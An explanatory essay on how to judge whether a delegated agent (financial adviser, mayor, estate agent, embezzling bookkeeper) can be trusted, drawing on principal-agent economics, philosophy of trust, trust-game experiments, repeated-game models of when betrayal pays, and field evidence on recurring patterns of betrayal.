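# Judging whether an agent can be trusted: signals, track records and predictable betrayal

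## What is a trustworthy agent, and what counts as betrayal?

Most people entrust something important to others, such as their savings to an adviser or a lawsuit to a lawyer, and a growing number give tasks to AI systems that work with little supervision. Whoever takes on the task usually knows more about it than the person who delegated it, and can often gain by doing it badly or dishonestly. Judging in advance whether they will is an old problem. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have worked on it mostly separately, and their terms overlap but don't match exactly.

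A retired teacher gives a financial adviser $200,000 to invest. She is the *principal*, the party who delegates a task and bears the result. He is the *agent*, the person, organisation or system that acts for the principal. Two funds would suit her equally well, except that one charges 1.5 per cent a year more and pays the adviser a commission out of the extra charge. If she knew this, she would choose the cheaper fund. The commission gives him a reason to choose the other, which would cost her an extra $3,000 in the first year. Their *alignment*, the degree to which an agent's own goals match what the principal wants from it, is therefore imperfect.

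The client gets a statement every quarter, but she does not see whether her adviser spent a day comparing funds or ten minutes. This is *hidden action*, conduct of the agent that the principal cannot observe. He also knows things that she does not, such as the size of his commission and whether he would steer a client into a bad fund to get it. This is *hidden information*, facts known to the agent but not to the principal, including the agent's own goals. Economists usually use the terms moral hazard and adverse selection instead. *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) traces both terms to insurance, where customers with cover take less care and customers who want cover overstate how careful they are. In the textbook model of adverse selection, the hidden fact is how productive the agent is. An agent's results tend to reveal his skill eventually, but they may not reveal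 his goals.

The resulting loss is called the *agency cost*. In a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm, Michael Jensen and William Meckling split it into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains after both. The teacher might pay a second adviser $500 to look over the portfolio, and her first adviser might buy insurance against claims from his clients. She pays the $500 even if her first adviser is perfectly honest, because she cannot tell that he is.

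In the standard economic model, the agent dislikes effort, the principal cannot see it, and nothing outside the contract gives the agent a reason to work. An agent on a flat fee therefore does nothing, and a principal who understands this does not trust him. The law, by contrast, treats the agent as a fiduciary, someone whose position obliges him to serve another's interests. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber give the example of a son who holds his mother's power of attorney and may not give himself her property, even if the document includes no such duty. They also point out that many real agents work for fixed pay with no performance terms, which is hard to reconcile with the standard model unless something outside the contract motivates them. They suggest legal penalties, social norms and market standards.

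### Trust and reliance

*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) quotes a widely used definition of trust as an "intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. This seems too broad. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on anything he felt towards them. For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. If the teacher feels safe only because she knows that a regulator will inspect the adviser's files this month, she is relying on the inspection.

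The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust doesn't require goodwill. On the view he set out in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), I trust you when I believe you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, most often because you want our dealings to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine, in his term. An adviser who looks after the teacher because he hopes she will recommend him to her friends fits Hardin's account well, but on Baier's account she relies on him and does not yet trust him.

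We think this disagreement is about more than a word, because the two accounts diverge when circumstances change. Suppose the teacher tells her adviser that she is moving abroad, will close the account in a month and knows nobody who needs his services. The adviser has now lost most or all of the reason Hardin gives for good conduct, but any goodwill he had remains. In Hardin's favour, an outsider can often work out where an agent's interests lie, whereas goodwill is hard to see and easy to fake. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

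Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber define trust by behaviour rather than state of mind, because nobody can observe a state of mind. In their definition, the principal's decision to rely on the agent is her best response to what she expects of him, and his decision to perform is his best response to what he expects of her. That may be good enough for designing contracts, but it leaves out what the teacher most wants to know, which is how the adviser would behave if the incentives changed. *Trustworthiness* is therefore the disposition to honour a principal's reliance even when the agent would gain by betraying it. The motive can be affection, principle or professional pride.

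Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), named three grounds on which people find someone trustworthy. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is a wish to do the other party good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the other party finds acceptable. A betrayal nearly always shows a lack of integrity, but it doesn't show a lack of ability, and a fraud that runs for years may even prove ability. Nor does it always show a lack of benevolence, since an adviser who robs a client to pay for his daughter's operation may have wished the client well but wanted the operation more. Inferring benevolence and integrity from ability is probably a more common mistake than inferring incompetence from betrayal. A client who sees good returns has learned something about her adviser's ability,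 and is apt to credit him with the other two qualities as well.

### What counts as betrayal

People readily accuse others of betrayal, but the concept has had little analysis. Jackson (2000), in *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal*, an essay that approaches the subject through Jane Austen's novels, remarks that little had been written about what the term means. An exception is *Betrayal of trust in organizations*, in which Elangovan and Shapiro (1998) took the betrayer's point of view instead of the victim's and distinguished betrayal from deviant and antisocial behaviour at work. They define betrayal as a voluntary violation of expectations that both parties know about and that matter to the relationship, with the potential to harm the one who trusted.

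Under this definition, the adviser does not betray the teacher by buying tobacco shares if she never told him she objects to them and he had no way to guess it. Potential harm is enough, so an adviser who secretly stakes her money on his brother's restaurant has betrayed her even if the restaurant flourishes. But the definition leaves out motive, so it also covers a doctor who breaks a promise of full candour to spare a dying patient distress. That may be wrong, but it is a different wrong from selling the patient's records. A narrower definition is more useful for deciding whom to trust when an agent could gain by disloyalty: *betrayal* is a knowing breach, for the agent's own ends, of an expectation the principal relied on.

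Three other things can leave the principal just as badly off:

- Incompetence. The adviser misreads a table of fees and buys the expensive fund by mistake, with no commission in it for him.
- Honest disagreement. He believes that her plan to hold only bonds will ruin her once inflation rises, tells her so, and with her grudging consent buys shares, which then fall.
- Changed circumstances. He promised that she could withdraw her money within a day, and meant it, but in a market panic the fund suspends withdrawals.

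The teacher's quarterly statement may look the same in all these cases as it would after a betrayal. The difference lies in what the adviser knew and wanted, which is hidden from the teacher, but there are some outward clues. An adviser who honestly disagrees with a client usually says so beforehand, while betrayal usually requires concealment. An incompetent adviser's mistakes should also sometimes favour the client, so if every mistake earns the adviser a commission, incompetence is an unlikely explanation.

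People seem to judge by intention when they can. Elangovan, Auer-Rizzi and Szabo (2007), in *Why don't I trust you now?*, studied how trust erodes in organisations. They concluded that employees may forgive a manager for a single lapse but not for repeated ones, and that they need to be convinced that he did his best to prevent the lapse. Judging this way is sensible, but it gives someone who betrays trust deliberately a reason to claim incompetence.

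### The loyal agent and the opportunist

Two invented characters are the *loyal agent*, which keeps faith whatever the temptation, and the *opportunist*, which keeps faith only while that is in its interest. *Temptation* here means what an agent gains immediately by betraying, beyond what it gets by keeping faith. The two may act exactly alike while keeping faith is in the opportunist's interest, for instance because the adviser would lose a good client if she found out about a betrayal.

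Hardly anyone is either of these characters. One adviser might turn down $3,000 but give in at $300,000. Another might be scrupulous with clients he has met and careless with the rest. People also change when they fall into debt or move to a new employer, and Elangovan and Shapiro's account of the betrayer's decision includes such situational pressure alongside self-interest. An AI system can also change when its developer retrains it, even if it keeps its name. The two characters are still useful as reference points, and in one experiment they would behave differently from the first move.

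### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes the investment game, which most people now call the trust game. Two strangers each receive $10. The first, the sender, may pass any part of hers to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she passes. The trustee then decides how much to send back, and the game ends. If the sender passes *x* dollars and the trustee returns *y*, the sender finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* and the trustee with 10 + 3*x* − *y*.

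| Sender passes | Trustee receives | Trustee returns | Sender ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| $10 | $30 | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| $10 | $30 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The trustee's temptation is *y*, the money he would otherwise give back. The sender breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum. A trustee who cares only about his own money keeps everything he receives. A sender who foresees this passes nothing, and they each go home with $10 when they could have shared $40.

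In this design, the players interact once and anonymously, and not even the experimenter can match a decision to a person. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015) explains that this removes reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to behave well. There is no hidden action either, since the sender sees exactly what the trustee returns, though she cannot do anything about it. She does not, however, know the trustee's character.

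In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 senders sent money. They sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back, an average loss of 50 cents, according to Croson and Buchan (1999) in *Gender and Culture*. But trustees differed widely in what they returned. EconPort's teaching summary of the study, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing. Another twelve (eleven, by the count in *Reciprocal Motives*) returned more than the sender had risked. So about two-fifths of these students acted as opportunists would, about as many kept faith at a real cost to themselves, and a few fell in between.

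Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first group had done. Only six of the 24 trustees who had been sent more than $1 returned a dollar or nothing, and the average return rose to $6.46 on $5.36 sent. The rise in returns was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is tentative. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the game with five successive groups, found weaker and more mixed signs that such reports make people behave more alike. If the effect is real, what some trustees returned depended on what they thought was normal rather than on a fixed disposition.

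The basic result has held up well. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study and records it as successful. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Kovacs and colleagues report that, on average, senders in these games passed 50 per cent of their money and trustees returned 37 per cent of what was available to them. At that rate, senders roughly break even by trusting a stranger. They come out slightly ahead if the money is tripled, but some experimenters only doubled it, so senders needed half of it back to break even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) notes that senders have lost on average in many of the studies.

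These percentages shouldn't be applied to financial advisers, because they depend partly on how the experiment is run. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, found that average sending ranged from 31 per cent in one study to 76 per cent in another. Differences in experimental procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in sending and 30 per cent of the variation in returning. Studies also calculate the percentage returned in different ways. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game online with 7,236 people in six rich countries, who sent 60 per cent and returned 34 per cent, but they counted the trustee's own starting money as part of the pot. If a sender passes six of her ten units, the pot is 28 units, made up of the tripled 18 and the trustee's own ten. Returning 34 per cent of it means giving back about 9.5 units, more than half of the tripled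 sum.

Much of what looks like trust and trustworthiness in the laboratory may be ordinary generosity or a preference for fairness. Kovacs and colleagues also had their participants play a dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. The amount people gave in that game was the best predictor of how much they sent in the trust game, better even than the return they expected. It was also the best predictor of how much they gave back as trustees.

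A trustee who keeps the money is not necessarily a traitor, since he has promised nothing and the rules permit it. Croson and Buchan asked trustees in their own version of the game how obliged they felt to return at least as much as the sender had passed, and 57 per cent of the women and 24 per cent of the men felt "extremely obligated". The others felt less obliged, and some of them may not have thought the sender was counting on getting the money back. If so, they were ungenerous, but they broke no expectation that both sides knew about. The adviser who takes the commission does break such an expectation, because he knows what his client hired him for.

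## When does betrayal pay?

A trustee who keeps the money in the trust game faces no consequences afterwards, because the game is over. Most agents outside the laboratory have more to lose. The teacher's adviser would lose her as a client by betraying her, and a simple calculation shows whether that loss would keep an opportunist honest.

### The condition for keeping faith

Suppose the adviser charges half a per cent of her $200,000, or $1,000 a year, and the expensive fund would pay him a one-off commission of $3,000. If she found out, she would leave, and he would fill the gap with a smaller client who pays $400 a year. Five quantities matter, with money counted in hundreds of dollars:

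- *c* = 10, his gain per period from loyalty
- *b* = 40, his gain in the period of betrayal (the fee and the commission together)
- *w* = 4, his gain per period after exposure
- *p* = 1, the chance of exposure (here she is certain to find out at the end of the year)
- *δ* = 0.9, the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one

The weight *δ* reflects both his impatience and the chance that the relationship will end anyway. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to him today, a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents, and so on.

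If he keeps faith every year, his gains add up to *c*/(1 − *δ*), which is 100. If he betrays her once, he gets *b* now. From next year on he gets *w* if she has found out and *c* if she hasn't, so the total is *b* + *δ*[*pw* + (1 − *p*)*c*]/(1 − *δ*), which is 76. Setting the first total at or above the second and rearranging gives the condition for an opportunist to keep faith:

*b* − *c* ≤ *δp*(*c* − *w*)/(1 − *δ*)

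The left side is the temptation, here 30, and the right side is the expected loss from exposure, here 54, so the adviser does not betray her. The condition is the same if he plans to keep betraying her until she catches him, because he faces the same choice again after each year he escapes detection.

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give an equivalent condition for when exposure is certain. They call an informal agreement that rests on this condition a relational contract. They prefer to call the resulting confidence "assurance" rather than trust, a distinction close to Baier's between relying on people and trusting them.

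Changing any one of the other four values is enough to reverse the result:

| Change | Temptation | Expected loss | The opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 54 | keeps faith |
| *b* rises from 40 to 70 | 60 | 54 | betrays |
| *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 30 | 24 | betrays |
| *w* rises from 4 to 7 | 30 | 27 | betrays |
| *p* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 30 | 27 | betrays |

The adviser's character is the same in every row, but his circumstances change. The fund might double its commission, the teacher might mention that she is thinking of moving abroad, or better-paying clients might start seeking him out. The fund might also hide its charges in the paperwork so well that the teacher has only an even chance of noticing them.

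Smaller changes can also add up. Suppose the commission rises to $4,000, *δ* slips to 0.88 and a replacement client would pay $500. The temptation is then 40 and the expected loss just under 37, so he betrays her, although no two of these changes would have been enough. A client who watches for one large change in her adviser's situation could easily miss several smaller ones.

Slow detection helps an opportunist in two ways. If the fund pays the adviser $3,000 every year and the teacher takes two years to notice, he collects twice, which is worth $5,700 to him today. He also loses her fees a year later, which reduces that loss to $4,860. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, argue that an agent who earns no more than he could elsewhere has nothing to lose, so the principal has to pay him a premium whose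 present value exceeds what he could gain by cheating. The premium must be larger the longer cheating takes to detect and the shorter the relationship is likely to be. If the teacher bargains her adviser down from $1,000 to $700 a year, she saves $300 a year, but his expected loss from betraying her falls from $5,400 to $2,700, and betrayal becomes worth his while.

In the model, a principal who knows all the numbers is never surprised. She pays the premium or, if it costs too much, doesn't hire the agent. Betrayal occurs when the agent's estimate of what he could gain is higher than hers. This is also a problem of hidden information, but a more ordinary one than hidden character, since the teacher may only be unaware of the size of a commission.

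Field and laboratory evidence mostly fits the inequality. Gibbons and Henderson cite three studies. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff found that suppliers to Vietnamese firms in the 1990s gave buyers more time to pay when few similar suppliers were nearby, which would have made it hard for a buyer who defaulted to find a replacement. In a study of 161 countries from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to seize foreign-owned oil assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Gibbons and Henderson call this evidence illustrative, and the field studies can't rule out other explanations.

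They also consider temptations that vary over time. Two parties may sensibly begin by cooperating even though both expect cooperation to end if an unusually large temptation arrives. If the parties are patient enough, they can instead cooperate fully in ordinary periods and only partly when temptation is high. The teacher could do something similar by leaving routine decisions to her adviser and asking for a second opinion whenever he wants to move most of her money at once.

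### When both sides know the last period

Suppose the teacher and her adviser both know that she will close her account in ten years. In the tenth year he has no future fees to lose, so if he is an opportunist, he will take the commission. She can foresee this and will want to leave after nine years. But then the ninth year is the last, and he has no reason to turn down the commission then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Klein and colleagues point out that no premium is large enough to prevent this.

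The economist Reinhard Selten made the puzzle famous in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. The following payoffs fit the general form given in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). If the competitor stays out, it gets nothing and the chain earns 2. If it opens and the chain tolerates it, the competitor earns ½ and the chain gets nothing. If it opens and the chain starts a price war, the competitor loses ½ and the chain loses 1.

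In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it will tolerate the newcomer. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. By this argument, all 20 competitors open shops and the chain never fights, although one would expect it to fight the first few to frighten off the rest. Selten called this a paradox because he expected well-informed people to ignore the argument even though he could find no fault in it.

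The argument works only if both sides can identify the last period. Suppose the adviser does not discount future money at all, but there is a one in ten chance each year that the relationship will end. It lasts ten years on average, as long as the fixed arrangement that unravelled, but *δ* is now 0.9 in every year, so he keeps faith. If the chance of ending is one in five, *δ* is 0.8 and he betrays her. A firm can also outlast its dealings with any one client. Klein and colleagues note that a firm with a saleable brand name still has something to lose in its last dealings with a customer. An adviser who hopes to sell his practice when he retires is in the same position if the buyer would hear about the betrayal.

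Doubt about the agent's type also stops the unravelling. Kreps and Wilson suppose that the competitors see a small chance that the chain profits from price wars. With the numbers above and a chance of one in ten, the first 17 competitors stay out. An ordinary chain would certainly fight any of the first 16 that entered, because giving in even once would reveal that it was ordinary. It might give in to the 17th, but a price war is still likely enough to keep that competitor out. The same logic can keep an opportunist honest for years if his clients think he might be loyal. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) extends it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

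People in experiments don't reason all the way back from the end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the game's parameters significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. Strict backward reasoning predicts no cooperation whatever the parameters. But players do take the ending into account. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel), players predicted each other's moves fairly accurately and expected play to develop differently depending on whether the game had a fixed end. For the teacher, this suggests that a known end date is a reason to take more care as it approaches, but not a reason to avoid hiring altogether.

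### Hold-up

An opportunist can sometimes act openly. In a *hold-up*, one side makes an investment that is useful only in this relationship, and the other side then demands better terms. In *How Organizations Behave*, Gibbons (2003) credits the economist Oliver Williamson with the argument that firms often bring an activity in-house to avoid hold-ups.

In an example from Klein and colleagues, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from another publisher nearby is $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day after running costs. The first publisher can now announce that business is bad and that he can pay only $3,600. The owner's best choice is to accept,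 since every alternative is worse, and he then loses $1,900 a day. Without the rival offer, the publisher could push the price down almost to $2,500 before the owner would do better by moving the press.

The press owner can also exploit the newspaper. If the newspaper can't find another press that night, the owner can invent a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues observe that such claims are hard to disprove in court. They are also hard to distinguish from requests prompted by a real change in circumstances, which would not be a betrayal.

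Hold-up still fits the inequality. The victim can see what is happening, so *p* is 1, but he can't leave without a large loss. The other side therefore loses little or nothing by behaving badly, so *w* is close to *c* and the right side is close to zero. Suppose the teacher's adviser puts her savings into a product that charges 7 per cent for early withdrawal. Leaving him would now cost her $14,000. Even if she finds out about the next commission, she may well stay and keep paying his fee.

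If people worry about hold-up, we would expect them to avoid depending on outsiders where a sudden refusal would hurt most. Klein and colleagues find this pattern in publishing. Newspapers, which must print every night, generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because they plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. Magazines fall in between and tend to use outside printers on long contracts. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because newspapers and book publishers also differ in how steadily they keep a press busy. Fear of hold-up also does harm even when hold-up never happens, because people buy standby equipment, keep larger stocks, or decide not to invest.

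### Rewarding what is measured

A principal can also create a temptation by accident. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which this can happen.

In the model, an agent divides his time between two tasks, and the principal can measure his results on only one of them. The tasks are equally tiring per hour. On a fixed wage, the agent works until more work would be unpleasant, and he divides his time as the principal asks because he doesn't mind how it is split. But if the measured task earns him even a small bonus, he spends all his time on it, because time on the other task earns him nothing extra.

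Suppose a builder willingly works eight hours a day, and the value of his work to the homeowner is the hours he spends on quality multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed wage he spends four hours on each, which is worth 16. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing early, he works ten hours, all of them on speed, and his work is worth zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. This result depends on the two tasks competing for the agent's attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for paying teachers by test scores would be stronger.

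This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. Commercial construction contracts often include one, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality. They also cite research on electronics companies, which sell partly through their own employees and partly through independent agents on commission. The best predictor of using employees was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales.

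In the inequality, the chance of exposure for neglecting an unmeasured task is close to zero, and so is the expected loss. Any temptation is then enough, and the bonus provides one. The resulting behavior is not always betrayal, because a teacher who spends the year on practice tests may honestly believe that the school is paying her to do so. It is different when a teacher gives her pupils the answers, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

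The case for a fixed wage assumes that the agent does some work without a bonus and is willing to do it the way the principal wants. A principal who removes a harmful bonus therefore relies on motives that the standard model leaves out, and she should have some reason to think her agent has them.

### Agents who keep faith when betrayal pays

In an anonymous game that people play only once, the expected loss from betrayal is zero, so the inequality predicts that every trustee will keep everything, but many trustees in the original trust game gave something back. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) call it a common observation that people sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In an earlier version of their study, *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated games against robots, and differences unrelated to cognitive ability predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation.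 People are unlikely to cooperate with a robot out of kindness, so part of the bias may be habit.

One way to repair the account is to include the agent's conscience, measured by how much money he would give up rather than betray someone. Suppose the adviser would give up $1,000 rather than betray a client. He now betrays her only if the temptation exceeds the expected loss by more than $1,000, and none of the four changes in the table is big enough. But in a year he knows is the last, the expected loss is zero, and he would still betray her for a $3,000 commission. So even a modest conscience can offset a moderate change in incentives, but it may not prevent betrayal when all the incentives to stay loyal are gone.

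Gibbons and Henderson count status, autonomy and a feeling of belonging among an agent's payoffs. This is realistic, but it can explain any choice after the fact. If an agent turns down a large bribe, one can always say that his conscience was worth more to him. An outsider can often estimate a commission, a fee or the chance that an audit will find something. It is much harder to find evidence of how much an agent values his conscience, other than the act it is supposed to explain.

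The inequality also assumes that both sides know what counts as betrayal. Gibbons and Henderson give the example of a Toyota assembly line, where workers who see a problem pull a cord that can stop the whole line. A worker who pulls it for a trivial fault may be avoiding work, or may have misunderstood which faults matter. A supervisor who punishes him may think the worker was cheating, while the worker may think the supervisor has broken the company's promise. Either could then retaliate for a betrayal that never happened.

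The account therefore predicts loyalty more reliably than betrayal. If the expected loss is far larger than the temptation, and the agent knows it, even an opportunist has good reason to stay loyal, and the principal can worry less about his character. If the temptation is larger than the expected loss, some agents will betray her and others won't, and she cannot tell from the five quantities which kind she hired.

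## Which patterns of betrayal recur?

A principal seldom knows her agent's temptation and expected loss well enough to compare them. She can more easily recognise situations in which temptation tends to outweigh the expected loss. Researchers have looked for such situations among online sellers, mayors, estate agents, embezzlers and spies. The evidence varies a good deal in quality, and one well-known result now looks doubtful.

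### The approaching end

eBay sellers depend on ratings from past buyers, but a seller who is closing down no longer needs good ones. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving eBay than over their careers as a whole.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) describe collecting the feedback histories of 819 sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies (collectible soft toys) in the winter of 2002–03 and looking them up again in January 2004. By then 152 had not traded for 45 days, and another 104 accounts no longer existed. Among the departed sellers whose records they could still read, 4.38 per cent of the comments on the last 25 sales were negative or neutral, compared with 1.61 per cent over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive comments received 11 negative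 ones in her last 25 sales.

She was an exception. Departing sellers averaged about 1.1 bad comments in their last 25 sales, compared with a normal 0.4, so the typical one still satisfied nearly all her customers. Some of the extra complaints may have had innocent causes, such as a seller falling ill, sending parcels late and then giving up the business.

Buyers could have predicted part of this, because sellers who already had more negative comments were more likely to leave in a burst of bad sales. But a buyer usually couldn't know that a seller was about to leave, and the overall score was little help because eleven bad comments hardly change an average over more than 22,000 sales.

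Everyone may know years ahead when an elected politician will leave office. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. They may stand again after a break, but only 12 per cent of the mayors in their second term in 2001–04 won in 2008. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to examine the accounts and inspect public works. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to compare mayors who could run again with those who could not.

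Ferraz and Finan counted rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated prices as corruption. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, the administration invited bids to supply school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and a firm owned by the mayor's brother was the only one to bid in time. Auditors linked 5.5 per cent of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the towns and the mayors, Ferraz and Finan estimate that first-term mayors, who could run again, stole 27 per cent less than second-term mayors, or about $55,000 less per municipality.

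But second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. Having won two elections, they may be more skilled at both politics and stealing, and they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won in 2000 with towns where he had narrowly lost, and found the same pattern. The pattern also held when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win again, and when they compared mayors with equal political experience.

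They concede that they cannot entirely rule out learning, but it doesn't easily explain where the gap appeared. In municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor, the two groups differed little, while in those without local media the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. This is slightly surprising, since voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor. The most likely explanation is that journalists and prosecutors restrain a mayor even in his last term, when voters can no longer remove him.

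Ferraz and Finan explain the gap by weighing temptation against expected loss, as in the case of the teacher's adviser. The prospect of re-election doesn't deter everyone, though, since auditors found at least one instance of corruption in 79 per cent of the municipalities.

### Superior knowledge

Homeowners hire an estate agent partly because he knows what their house is worth, so they are badly placed to judge his advice to accept an offer. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 today or $311,100 after another week and a half of viewings, and the agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the price. Waiting would bring the owner nearly all of the extra $11,100. It would bring the agent about $166 for the extra work, so he has a reason to tell the owner that the first offer is the best she will get.

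Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that real-estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for the features recorded in the data. The comparison is useful because agents have the same expertise in both cases and only their share of the price changes.

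But the comparison works only if the houses are alike. A listing may mention a new kitchen or a fine view that the standard data on rooms and floor area leave out. When Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) included the wording of the listings in their analysis, in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, the premium on agents' own houses dissipated. In an earlier version, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) first found a premium of 3 to 4 per cent in both Phoenix and Atlanta, and it also dissipated once they included the wording. They conclude that earlier researchers had mistaken differences between the houses for the effect of the agents' superior knowledge.

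Adjusting for the wording of listings may remove some of the effect that Levitt and Syverson were looking for, because agents write the listings and may take more trouble over those for their own homes. Even so, 3.7 per cent is no longer a safe estimate of what clients lose through disloyal advice. Agents do have an incentive to give such advice, but how often they act on it is unsettled.

Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero made a similar comparison for Canadian financial advisers in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021). The advisers typically invested their own money much as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought expensive funds and did about as badly as their clients, and they kept investing this way after leaving the industry. So an adviser who recommends a costly fund may sincerely believe in it, even if he earns a commission on it.

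Before taking advice, a client can find out how her agent is paid and ask what he does with his own money or house. If he recommends one fund and holds another, she should ask why. An agent who holds the fund he recommends is probably not betraying her, though he may still lose her money.

### Pressure, opportunity and self-justification

Some bookkeepers handle the same accounts honestly for years and then start stealing from them, which neither a known end date nor superior knowledge explains. The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed more than a hundred prisoners for *Other People's Money* (1953), his study of embezzlers. He left out people who had taken their jobs in order to steal, so his subjects had started in good faith.

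Cressey looked for an explanation that would fit every case, and revised it whenever a prisoner's story contradicted it. In the final version, a person has a financial problem that he feels he can't tell anyone about. He realises that his position would let him solve it in secret. He also finds a way of describing the theft that lets him keep thinking of himself as trustworthy, for instance that he is only borrowing the money. Later writers called these three conditions pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, and together they are now known as the *fraud triangle*.

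Rationalisation makes betrayal easier for a person with a conscience. An adviser who would give up $1,000 to avoid robbing a client might give up only $100 to avoid "borrowing" from her until the end of the month.

Cressey interviewed only convicted embezzlers. He had no comparison group of employees who had the same secret debts and access to money but stayed honest, so his three conditions may be common among embezzlers and still predict embezzlement poorly. The prisoners may also have come up with their justifications after the crime. An employer can't easily detect a debt that an employee is hiding or know how he justifies stealing to himself. Opportunity is the condition she can judge best beforehand, because she can look at who approves payments and who checks them.

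The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has a much larger collection of cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Some of its findings fit Cressey's account. More than half of the frauds involved missing controls or someone overriding existing ones, and 45 per cent of the perpetrators had suffered a setback at work, such as a poor appraisal or fear of losing their job. But ACFE has no figures for honest employees, many of whom have also had poor appraisals.

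The losses rose steeply with both length of service and rank:

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year with the organisation | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

These figures don't show that long-serving staff are the least trustworthy. Median loss measures how much a typical fraud cost, not how often fraud happened. The share of cases doesn't measure risk either. People with up to five years' service account for 55 per cent of the cases, but if they also make up 55 per cent of all staff, they are no more likely to steal than anyone else.

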